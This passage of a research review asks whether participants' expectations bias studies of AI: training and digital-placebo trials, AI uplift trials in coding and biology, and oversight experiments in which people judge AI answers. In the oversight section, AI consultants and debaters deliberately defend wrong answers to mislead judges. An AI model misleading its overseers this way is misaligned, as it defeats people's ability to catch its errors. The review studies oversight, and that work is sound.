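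Students who had practised the visual task did better on a version with spoken letters, whatever the researchers had told them to expect. Even those who expected no benefit on this version outperformed students who had practised general knowledge and expected to improve. So expectations can't explain all of the benefit of this training, at least on a closely related task.

It is less clear that expectations had no effect. The presentation may not have changed students' expectations much, because it did not significantly change their answers when the researchers asked whether training was improving their memory. The Bayes factor of about 3.6 to 1 is moderate evidence of no effect on the spoken version, but the published test result is also compatible with a difference of roughly half a standard deviation.

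Parong, Seitz and colleagues (2022), in *Expectation effects in working memory training*, tried harder to change what people believed. They told some participants that training would improve their performance and others that it would worsen it. After ten of the twenty training sessions, participants took tests that the researchers had secretly made easier or harder to support what each group had been told. On a seven-point scale, people who had heard the positive message rated the benefits of training at 5.24, while those who had heard the negative one were still only neutral, at 4.07.

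After the training, people with positive expectations did better across ten cognitive tests (p = 0.044), and people who had practised an n-back task did better than those who had practised trivia (p = 0.027). Parong and colleagues halved both p-values because they had predicted which groups would do better. Without halving, the values would be about 0.09 and 0.05, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers also analysed only 125 of the 235 people they had assigned, partly because many dropped out or did not follow the training instructions.

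The positive message had a significant effect on four of the ten tests. The largest difference, on a test of abstract reasoning, was roughly half a standard deviation after adjustment for earlier scores. This difference probably overstates how much ordinary optimism would help, because it is the largest of ten results and compares a positive message with a negative one. The overall difference was no longer significant a week later, after the researchers had revealed the deception. It may have faded because participants knew the truth or because they had gone a week without training.

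Parong and colleagues found no significant interaction between expectation and training, and concluded that their effects are additive. But an experiment of this size could easily miss an interaction.

Shorter experiments on visual attention have produced conflicting results. Gonçalves et al. (2026) describe a 2019 experiment by Tiraboschi and colleagues in which people played Sudoku between two rounds of tests. On one attention test, only those who had read about the benefits of video games improved. They read this before the first round, so the reading might have lowered their initial scores instead of raising their later ones. Joessel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with more people and better blinding, and found no effect of positive or negative expectations.

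Gonçalves et al. tested 140 people with a ten-minute virtual-reality shooting game. Some first watched a video about the cognitive benefits of such games, while others heard that the game was a break. The main comparison was between 77 people who took an attention test before and after playing. Among them, the video raised belief in the game's benefits but did not significantly affect how much their scores improved. The data favoured no effect by about 5 to 1. But the researchers asked about these beliefs only after the second test, so some people may have based their answers on how well they thought the test had gone.

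### How much people improve with an inactive app

Trials of therapy apps sometimes use a digital placebo, a program that resembles the real app but contains less or none of its active ingredient. *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 trials that measured anxiety in 5,311 people, and compared symptoms before and after people used the digital placebo. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) did the same for depression, with 30 studies and 5,680 people.

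| Symptoms | People using a digital placebo | Improvement in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | All | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.38 |
| Depression | All | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Depression | Those with psychiatric disorders | 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The average for anxiety was 0.24 after a correction for possibly unpublished studies. Results varied far more between trials than expected by chance, especially for depression. In both reviews, people improved more if they had a psychiatric disorder or started with worse symptoms.

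The type of placebo also mattered in the anxiety trials. People improved least on placebos made by removing the active ingredient, rather than replacing or weakening it. This suggests that some digital placebos were not completely inactive. For example, a person may benefit from a few therapy exercises even if the full app contains many more.

### Natural recovery and regression to the mean

The figures in the table measure what Benedetti calls the placebo response, which also includes natural recovery and regression to the mean, so they are not estimates of how much expectations helped. Many episodes of anxiety and depression ease with time. Regression to the mean is likely because people often look for help when they feel unusually bad, and trials tend to admit people whose symptoms are above a certain threshold.

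If the average and spread of scores in the population stay the same, a person's expected second score is:

population average + r × (first score − population average)

Here r is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions. It is below 1 because questionnaires are imperfect and moods fluctuate.

Suppose the population averages 5 points on a depression questionnaire, the correlation between repeated scores (r) is 0.8, and a trial recruits people who average 15. Without treatment, their expected average the next time they fill in the questionnaire is 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 13. If scores in the trial have a standard deviation of 5, this 2-point fall is an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations. The people in this invented example improve almost as much as people given the digital placebos for depression did, although they have no app and no expectation of getting better.

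Both reviews found larger improvements among people who started with worse symptoms. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but expectations might also help these people more. Without an untreated group, the pattern does not show which explanation is right.

The improvement with a digital placebo is an upper limit on the placebo effect only if participants would not have got worse without it. If students join a trial just before their exams, for example, their anxiety might have risen without the placebo, in which case its effect would be larger than the improvement they report. A chatbot that seems to understand its users might also raise stronger expectations than the simple programs in many of these trials.

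### The Therabot trial

In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth published what the university describes as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. They randomly assigned 210 adults to use the chatbot, Therabot, or join a waiting list, according to CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through ads on Meta's platforms. For four weeks, they prompted the chatbot group every day to use Therabot.

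Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms among the 106 people who used Therabot. These users also said they could trust and communicate with it about as well as with a mental-health professional.

The waiting list controls for natural recovery and regression to the mean, because random assignment makes both equally likely in the two groups. Comparing the groups therefore provides much better evidence than the improvement among Therabot users alone. But the people on the list knew they had no chatbot, received no daily prompts and may have been disappointed. Some may also have put off seeking other help because they expected to get Therabot later. All of this could increase the difference between the groups.

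*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a National Elf Service review of the Therabot trial, lists three reasons the researchers gave for the chatbot's success: they had based it on established psychotherapy, people could use it at any time, and generative AI allowed personal, open-ended conversations. All three are plausible, but the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it cannot separate their effects from each other or from the effect of expecting to get better.

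The measured benefit of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that symptoms improve by 1.0 standard deviation with a chatbot, 0.7 with a convincing sham and 0.4 on a waiting list. The chatbot's benefit is then 0.6 compared with the waiting list but only 0.3 compared with the sham. The other 0.3 comes from expectation, attention and any other differences between the sham group and the waiting list. The Therabot trial compared the chatbot only with a waiting list, so it can't show what share of the benefit came from expectation.

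Much of the improvement that comes from expectation may be a real benefit to people who would otherwise get nothing, which matters to a health service deciding whether to offer them a chatbot. A service choosing between Therabot and a cheaper program would need to compare the two directly.

### Trials that compare an app with other help

Meta-analyses of smartphone apps for depression have found a small to moderate benefit on average, but no clear benefit in trials with active controls. This difference does not measure the effect of expectation, because trials with different controls often test different apps on different people, and the control activity may itself help. Few trials have used active controls, so their combined results could miss a modest benefit.

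Targeted Oncology's *Digital Mental Health App Reduces Anxiety but Not Depression* (2026) describes a trial in which breast cancer survivors received either a therapy app or educational material about mental health. Both groups improved by 0.60 to 1.24 standard deviations over 12 months. Anxiety fell by 1.43 points more with the app (p = 0.01), and depression by 0.98 points more (p = 0.06). The p-value for depression implies an interval from almost no difference to about 2 points in favour of the app, so the headline overstates the evidence that the app did not help with depression. A study of only the group given educational material would also have looked like a success. Without an untreated group, the trial cannot show how much of the improvement in both groups would have happened anyway.

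So et al. (2026) compared three groups, who received an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy with AI feedback, an online course without AI, or a control condition. Right after treatment, people in the course without AI had improved significantly more than the control group. If the researchers had tested only the AI version against the control group, they might have credited the AI with benefits that ordinary online therapy also provides.

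The odds of taking part in a given week were 23% higher with the AI version (95% interval 9% to 39%). People who expected more from a course with AI may have been more willing to continue, so expectation could explain some of this difference too. Using the AI's empathetic feedback was associated with almost ten times higher odds of staying with the course. That figure is harder to interpret because participants were not randomly assigned to use the feedback, and people who stay with a course have more opportunities to use its features.

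## Could expectations explain the gains measured in uplift studies?

Participants in an uplift study almost always know whether they have AI help, because researchers can rarely hide it, as practitioners told Paskov and colleagues in interviews. Researchers may treat the resulting expectations as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. Either way, it helps to know in which direction expectations could have moved a result, and whether the shift could have been large enough to change the conclusion.

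### How expectations can raise or lower a measured gain

Suppose an AI tool helps people a little. Expectations, and the behaviour that follows from them, could change the measured difference between the group with the tool and the control group in several ways:

| What people do | Effect on the measured gain |
|---|---|
| People with the tool try harder or persist longer | Larger |
| Controls lose heart because they missed out on the tool | Larger |
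| Controls try to beat the tool | Smaller |
| People trust the tool and check its work less | Larger for speed, smaller for quality |
| People keep using the tool where it does not help | Smaller |
| People drop out of one group more than the other | Larger or smaller |
| Controls secretly use AI | Smaller |
| Enthusiasts refuse to join a study in which they might lose the tool | Smaller, if they would have gained most |

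The effect of dropout depends partly on how researchers count the people who leave. Suppose a tool does nothing, and half the people in each group would score 40 and the other half 60. Half of the weaker people in the control group get discouraged and leave, while everyone in the tool group stays. If the researchers exclude the people who left, the control group's average rises from 50 to 53.3, and the tool appears to lower scores by 3.3 points. If the researchers give them a score of zero, the average falls to 40, and the tool appears to add 10 points.

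Secret use of AI is a bigger worry than in most drug trials. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people in the control group of a drug trial probably can't get hold of the drug, whereas anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. If everyone who uses AI benefits equally, then:

measured gain = true gain × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

A tool that adds 10 points would appear to add only 8 if everyone in the AI group and a fifth of the control group used it. Paying participants for good results gives them a realistic reason to do well, but it can make this underestimate worse by also giving the control group a reason to cheat.

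### A trial in which programmers misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked or none. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

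| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| The programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers thought it had taken about 80. A study that only asked them about their speed would have reported a substantial gain.

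The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about how AI changed the time, and weeks of using it barely altered their opinion.

The programmers also reported their own completion times, so their optimism could have affected the main result. Becker and colleagues checked this with screen recordings. On the recorded tasks, AI increased completion time by 25% according to the recordings and by 24% according to the programmers' reported times. People can evidently track their working time accurately and still misjudge how much time a tool saved them, because they never see how long the same task would have taken without it.

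Hopeful expectations do not readily explain a slowdown. If the programmers had worked harder with AI, or become discouraged without it, AI would have looked better than it was. If AI really cut a 100-minute task to 80 minutes, expectations would have had to lengthen those 80 minutes to 119, an increase of almost half, to produce the measured slowdown.

Optimism could still have contributed by making people use AI too much. Programmers could ignore AI whenever it was unhelpful, so at worst they should have been about as fast as without it. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism as one of five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. This is plausible, but they did not vary anyone's expectations, so they showed only that the programmers were both optimistic and slower with AI. Several programmers said that being in a study had led them to overuse AI. Those who reported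 experimenting with it or using it as much as possible slowed down somewhat more than the others, but the difference was not clear enough to be conclusive.

AI may also have made the work slower but easier. Some programmers said working with AI took less effort, and the recordings show that programmers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use it. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used. Slowing down is an expectation effect if programmers do it because they assume the AI is handling everything, but not if they knowingly accept a slower pace to save mental effort.

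The trial was less exposed to several other problems. Every programmer worked both with and without AI, so nobody had the disappointment of going without it for the whole study. They left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, and the slowdown was still 21% among programmers who finished everything. They broke the ban on AI in only 3 of 54 recorded tasks. But they could choose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they saved their best hours for the tasks without it, the trial would have exaggerated the slowdown. None reported doing this, though Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

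### When enthusiasts will not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. According to METR (2026), 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks, this time for $50 an hour. The original programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

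This looks like an improvement on the first trial, but METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown. A growing share of programmers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One reported not submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR thinks rising expectations of AI are the main reason, although the lower pay probably also contributed.

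Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time needed for 30% of tasks and saves 5% on the rest. If all tasks are equally long without AI, the average saving is 18.5%. But if programmers withhold every task in the first group from the experiment, it will find a saving of only 5%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the tasks best suited to AI never enter the experiment.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. This assumes that programmers know which tasks AI will help with most, even though the programmers in the first trial were wrong about whether it helped them on average. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives this assumption some support. It estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The difference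 is consistent with their predictions containing some information, but it could also be due to chance.

Some programmers also abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without it. This could bias the comparison between the remaining tasks. If people gave up on the hardest tasks when they could not use AI but finished equally hard ones when they could, the experiment would understate the benefit of AI.

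In a later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone worked with AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same model-training code run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with the older one reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two groups' expectations probably differed less than those of people working with and without AI. But anyone who recognised the newer model might still have expected more from it, just as people in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues rated a model more intelligent when its description exaggerated its abilities.

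### A biology trial with novices

Governments and AI companies also want to know whether AI could help amateurs do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience harmless tasks that stood in for stages of such work. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

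The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks:

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the control group succeeded, so there was no gain for expectations to explain. With so few successes, the true effect is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

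Expectations could have hidden a benefit if they led people in the AI group to trust bad advice. The models often gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks, and novices may lack the knowledge to notice. People in the control group could also have narrowed the gap by trying especially hard, but the trial provides little evidence for that, since both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout.

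The results on individual tasks were more favourable to AI, with higher success rates in the AI group for four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group managed, compared with 55.3% of the controls (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test for a benefit). In an unplanned analysis combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

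Persistence could have affected these results far more than those of the sham-AI experiments, where people had seconds to respond. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked over several weeks, so someone who believed a capable AI was helping might start again after a failure that would make another person give up. The control group might have been especially disappointed, because everyone had completed a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in.

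Several findings count against a large effect of this kind:

- Sixty-four people in each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Hourly pay gave both groups a reason to keep coming, however, so attendance is only a rough guide to persistence.
- The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. If they had done better only because they kept trying for longer, they should have needed more attempts.
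- Between the second week and the last, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them. If their confidence in AI had driven their performance, its effect should have faded.

The last of these changes might have strengthened another bias, because over the same period participants in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Their disappointment could have grown even as the AI group's confidence fell.

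Confidence more plausibly explains how people got started. More people in the AI group began the tasks, and they got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In one task they requested materials sooner than the controls but asked for the right ones at a similar rate. A confident novice might behave this way, but so might one who receives quick suggestions of mixed quality.

The researchers guarded well against bias in measuring the outcomes. They mixed samples from the two groups before testing, and the staff who assessed them did not know which group each sample came from. Only 4 of the 76 controls admitted to using AI, all occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. In a commentary published by METR, one of the trial's researchers writes that the result surprised most experts, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's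 real-world effect.

Novices have gained much more from AI on biology problems done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their odds of answering correctly were about four times as high as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Multiplying the logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, a standard conversion, gives a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. The average benefit in the sham-AI experiments was probably no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

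Discouragement could have made that gap look larger if people in the control group gave up on questions they found too hard. But for discouragement to explain the whole gap, the control group would have had to miss about 70% of the correct answers they could otherwise have given, so expectations probably explain no more than a modest part of this result.

### Coding trials that found gains

METR's slowdown was surprising partly because earlier trials of coding tools had found large gains. In a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues, as summarised by Becker and colleagues, programmers wrote a simple web server, and those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished in 56% less time. Copilot makes suggestions as people type, so the programmers almost certainly knew whether they had it. Automatic tests checked their code, so no grader's opinion of AI could have affected the result.

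Expectations could still have affected how fast participants worked. Suppose the controls were disappointed and took 10% longer than they otherwise would have. If they took 100 minutes, they would normally have taken 91, and the real saving would be 52% instead of 56%. Disappointment could explain the whole gain only if it more than doubled the time they took. Expectations could therefore have inflated the estimate somewhat, but they don't explain why there was a gain at all. The gain may not apply to ordinary programming, because the training data for language models probably included many similar web servers.

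Three workplace experiments by Cui and colleagues are more vulnerable to expectation effects. They found that AI increased output by 26%, measured mainly by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Counting pull requests doesn't require anyone to grade them, but as Becker and colleagues point out, programmers can divide the same work into more requests. People who know they have a new tool and want to show results might do this without getting more done. If splitting work this way raised the number of pull requests by 10%, the real gain would be about 15%.

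Newer studies of workplace records also suggest that extra code does not always lead to extra software. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully translate into software output. After firms adopted AI agents, which can do longer tasks on their own, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

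These programmers had not volunteered for an experiment, so they had less reason to please a researcher, though they may have wanted to please an employer who had paid for the tools. But the firms chose when to adopt AI, which makes the comparison weaker than a randomised trial in other respects.

The extra work for reviewers could come partly from confident users checking less. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 programmers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual output rose, but review times, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. People who trust AI too much would produce this pattern, but so would careful people using a tool that writes more code than their colleagues can review. Records of output are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

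### Uplift results from AI developers

AI companies also run uplift studies and report some of them in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Readers often cannot tell how exposed these studies are to expectation effects, because the cards leave out much of the method. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it was often very hard to tell from such documents what a study had involved: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" A reader who cannot find the time limit is unlikely to learn what participants heard about the model, whether they earned more for doing well, or whether the graders knew who had used it.

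Companies sometimes have good reason to withhold details of their trials. A full description of a trial on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as an example of safety concerns limiting what a company published. But revealing how a company paid its participants or introduced the model to them seems unlikely to cause harm.

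The interviews took place in mid-2025 and included only one person from an AI company, so they provide little evidence of how practice has changed since. The Active Site trial shows that researchers can disclose much more, even about a sensitive subject. Hong and colleagues published their analysis plan and code, and explained how they paid and trained participants and who knew which group each participant was in.

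AI developers' claims about how much AI speeds up their own research often rest on surveys, which are more exposed to expectation effects than any trial. *wunan's shortform* quotes a post by the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk about figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. Wijk suspects that these figures are inflated.

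METR's first trial suggests how large the error could be. Its programmers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast (100/80), but it actually made them 0.84 times as fast (100/119), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, a reported speed-up of 2 times would really be about 1.3. Their error could easily be smaller or larger, since they used a better model, which may really have helped them more, but they also worked for the company that made it.

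Surveys can still be useful. METR (2026), which has run one on AI use, considers them a flawed but helpful addition to other evidence. People struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately, but surveys are cheap and can cover subjects that are very hard to study in other ways. Their usefulness depends heavily on how researchers phrase the questions. To answer "How much faster are you with AI?", people have to imagine a version of their work that they never did, and they are likely to rely on their general opinion of AI instead.

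Outside reviewers have seen more of Anthropic's internal surveys than the public has. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic shared its survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants in a non-public document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined more broadly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Other researchers therefore cannot check how much of that evidence came from staff who already believed that AI was helping them.

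### How exposed each result is

An uplift study's vulnerability to expectation effects depends mainly on how easily participants' beliefs can affect the measured outcome. In a survey, participants can simply report what they believe. When researchers measure time or success, beliefs can affect the result only by changing what participants do, and a large gain is harder to explain this way than a small one.

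| Result | Likely direction of the bias | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Overstates the gain | Very high |
| Second programming experiment (METR) | Understates the gain, because enthusiasts withhold themselves or their tasks | High |
| 26% more output at work (Cui and colleagues) | Overstates the gain | Moderate |
| Novices' progress through the steps of laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Overstates the gain | Moderate |
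| 56% less time to write a web server (Peng and colleagues) | Overstates the gain | Low for whether there was a gain, moderate for its size |
| 19% slowdown among experienced programmers (Becker and colleagues) | Could go either way | Low to moderate, mainly through overuse of AI |
| Computer-based biology problems (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*) | Overstates the gain | Low |
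| Novices' completion of the core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Could go either way | Low, but the result is imprecise |
| Misuse trials by AI developers | Unknown | Unknown where the company does not describe its methods |

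## Could expectations distort experiments on human oversight of AI?

Oversight experiments measure how well people can catch an AI's mistakes, whereas uplift studies measure what people can do with an AI's help. Participants act as judges, deciding whether an AI's answer is right, usually on a subject they know little about, and researchers count how often they are correct. Some judges get help, such as a critique of the answer by another AI, an explanation of how the AI reached it, or a debate in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers. If the help works, people might use it to supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do, which researchers call scalable oversight.

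Researchers usually tell judges something about the AI beforehand, such as how capable it is, how often it makes mistakes or whether it might try to mislead them. Judges may also know or guess that an AI wrote the critique or the debate. Any of these beliefs could make them more or less willing to reject an answer. Their accuracy could then change even if their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed the same.

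### How a stated error rate changes accuracy

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to spot errors from their readiness to reject answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI as this kind of task, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives formulas for it. Let H be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects (hits) and F the share of correct answers that the judge also rejects (false alarms). Then:

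- sensitivity: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)
- threshold: c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling wrong answers from right ones. A positive c means the judge leans towards accepting answers, and a negative c means the judge leans towards rejecting them.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are. If wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a judge should reject only when the evidence is at least β times as likely for a wrong answer as for a correct one, where:

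β = share of answers that are correct / share that are wrong

A judge who expects 25% of answers to be wrong should therefore use β = 3, and one who expects 50% should use β = 1. The table below shows results for hypothetical judges who all have a d′ of 1 and choose the best threshold for the error rate they expect.

| | Expects 25% of answers to be wrong | Expects 50% of answers to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
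| Wrong answers rejected | 27% | 69% |
| Correct answers rejected | 5% | 31% |
| Overall accuracy if 25% really are wrong | 78% | 69% |
| Overall accuracy if 50% really are wrong | 61% | 69% |

The more suspicious judges catch two and a half times as many errors, although they are no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Their accuracy is about 9 percentage points lower if a quarter of the answers are wrong, and about 8 points higher if half are. An experiment that made one group more suspicious could therefore show a gain or loss of this size even if the help being tested did nothing.

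Real judges may not believe a stated error rate or adjust to it this neatly, but thresholds do move in practice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people using two kinds of decision aid had similar overall accuracy, but those whose AI made recommendations required less evidence before deciding. AI judges can show a similar pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when AI models saw a detailed record of how the work had been done, the share of correct work they rejected rose by 21 percentage points, while their d′ hardly changed.

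### Debates about stories the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with 19 people at New York University, most of them experienced competitive debaters. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted from the story. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The researchers ran both conditions with human experts and with the language model GPT-4.

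| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Debate had a significant advantage when humans argued (p = 0.04) but not when GPT-4 did.

The judges were unusually well prepared for deception. In regular feedback sessions, the group discussed how to question consultants. They learned not to believe an expert just for engaging with the judge, and that GPT-4's replies often revealed its deception when judges asked about the other answer.

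Judges were more likely to reject an answer when GPT-4 defended it than when a human consultant did. With human consultants, they rejected about 60% of wrong answers and, judging from their overall accuracy, about 12% of correct ones. This gives a d′ of 1.4 and a threshold of +0.5, which means they leaned towards believing the consultant. With GPT-4, they rejected 87% of wrong answers and 26% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.8 and a threshold of −0.2. The coaching could have made them more suspicious of GPT-4, but so could its poor arguments. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than the humans did and was bad at defending wrong answers.

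A badly placed threshold explains little of debate's advantage over consultancy with human judges. Their d′ in consultancy was 1.4, so the best possible threshold would have raised their accuracy only from about 74% to about 76%, still well below the 84% for debate.

Expectations could also have affected how hard the judges worked. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, and everyone knew which format they were judging. However, judges averaged 4.0 rounds of argument in consultancies and 2.7 in debates, so they don't seem to have given up early on consultancy. A bigger problem is that Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, and by then the mix of participants had changed. Debate's advantage was only just significant after they adjusted for differences between judges (p = 0.049).

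### Why trust matters more in consultancy than in debate

Khan and colleagues tested debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges benefited substantially from these debates. In consultancy, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result.

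Consultants in these experiments defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes them gets 50% right. A judge's general trust in AI therefore has a large effect on accuracy. This trust matters much less in a debate, because the judge knows that one of the two debaters is wrong, however reliable the model usually is.

If judges do not know how often a consultant is wrong, comparing debate with consultancy can exaggerate the benefit of debate. For example, judges with a d′ of 1.4 would get about 76% right if they knew that the consultant was wrong half the time, but about 70% if they thought it was wrong only a quarter of the time. Debate would then appear 6 percentage points better, even if having an opponent to point out mistakes added nothing.

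### When judges know the AI is usually right

Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic comparison, in which the AI gave its own answer and was right 75% of the time. Their first study had 192 participants, who each answered four questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. The researchers told participants that it was "right most of the time, but not always", and used a comprehension question to check that they had understood this.

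Half of the participants also read arguments by the model for both possible answers. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% in the other group, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more. Neither group did better than the model alone. Across both groups, participants reached the correct answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model had originally been wrong, and in 20 of those the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation.

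The arguments did help when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), but expectation might explain part of this result. Only the group that read the arguments saw a warning that at least one of them must have a problem, such as bad logic or a made-up fact. After talking to the model, this group raised the odds they gave to its answer about threefold, compared with fivefold in the other group. This is how people would behave if the warning had simply made them more suspicious.

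However, greater suspicion alone should also have made participants reject more correct answers, and Recchia and colleagues found no such increase. The arguments may therefore have helped people recognise errors. To test this, researchers could give the same warning to a group that does not see the arguments.

The second study gave both groups the same description of the AI. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer to each question and read that its answers were usually but not always correct. One group also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up.

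Accuracy did not differ significantly with the suggestions (73%) and without them (74%). In both groups, people's confidence in GPT-4's answer increased after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Paying some of them $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The description of GPT-4 as usually correct may have contributed, but nobody read a different description, so its effect cannot be estimated from this study.

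Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers and got 73% right on average. Their scores varied much more than those of people who saw GPT-4's answers but no suggestions, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4. Two of the ten scored higher than everyone in the main study. This group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the pattern suggests that many people in the main study largely accepted GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were right.

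Accepting an AI's answers can be a sensible response to an accurate description of it. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could consult a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that people may have answered the factual questions they knew and left the rest to the chatbot. This strategy raises accuracy without anyone recognising a mistake, so it would be of little use with an AI that knows more than its judges about everything.

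### A newer test of debate

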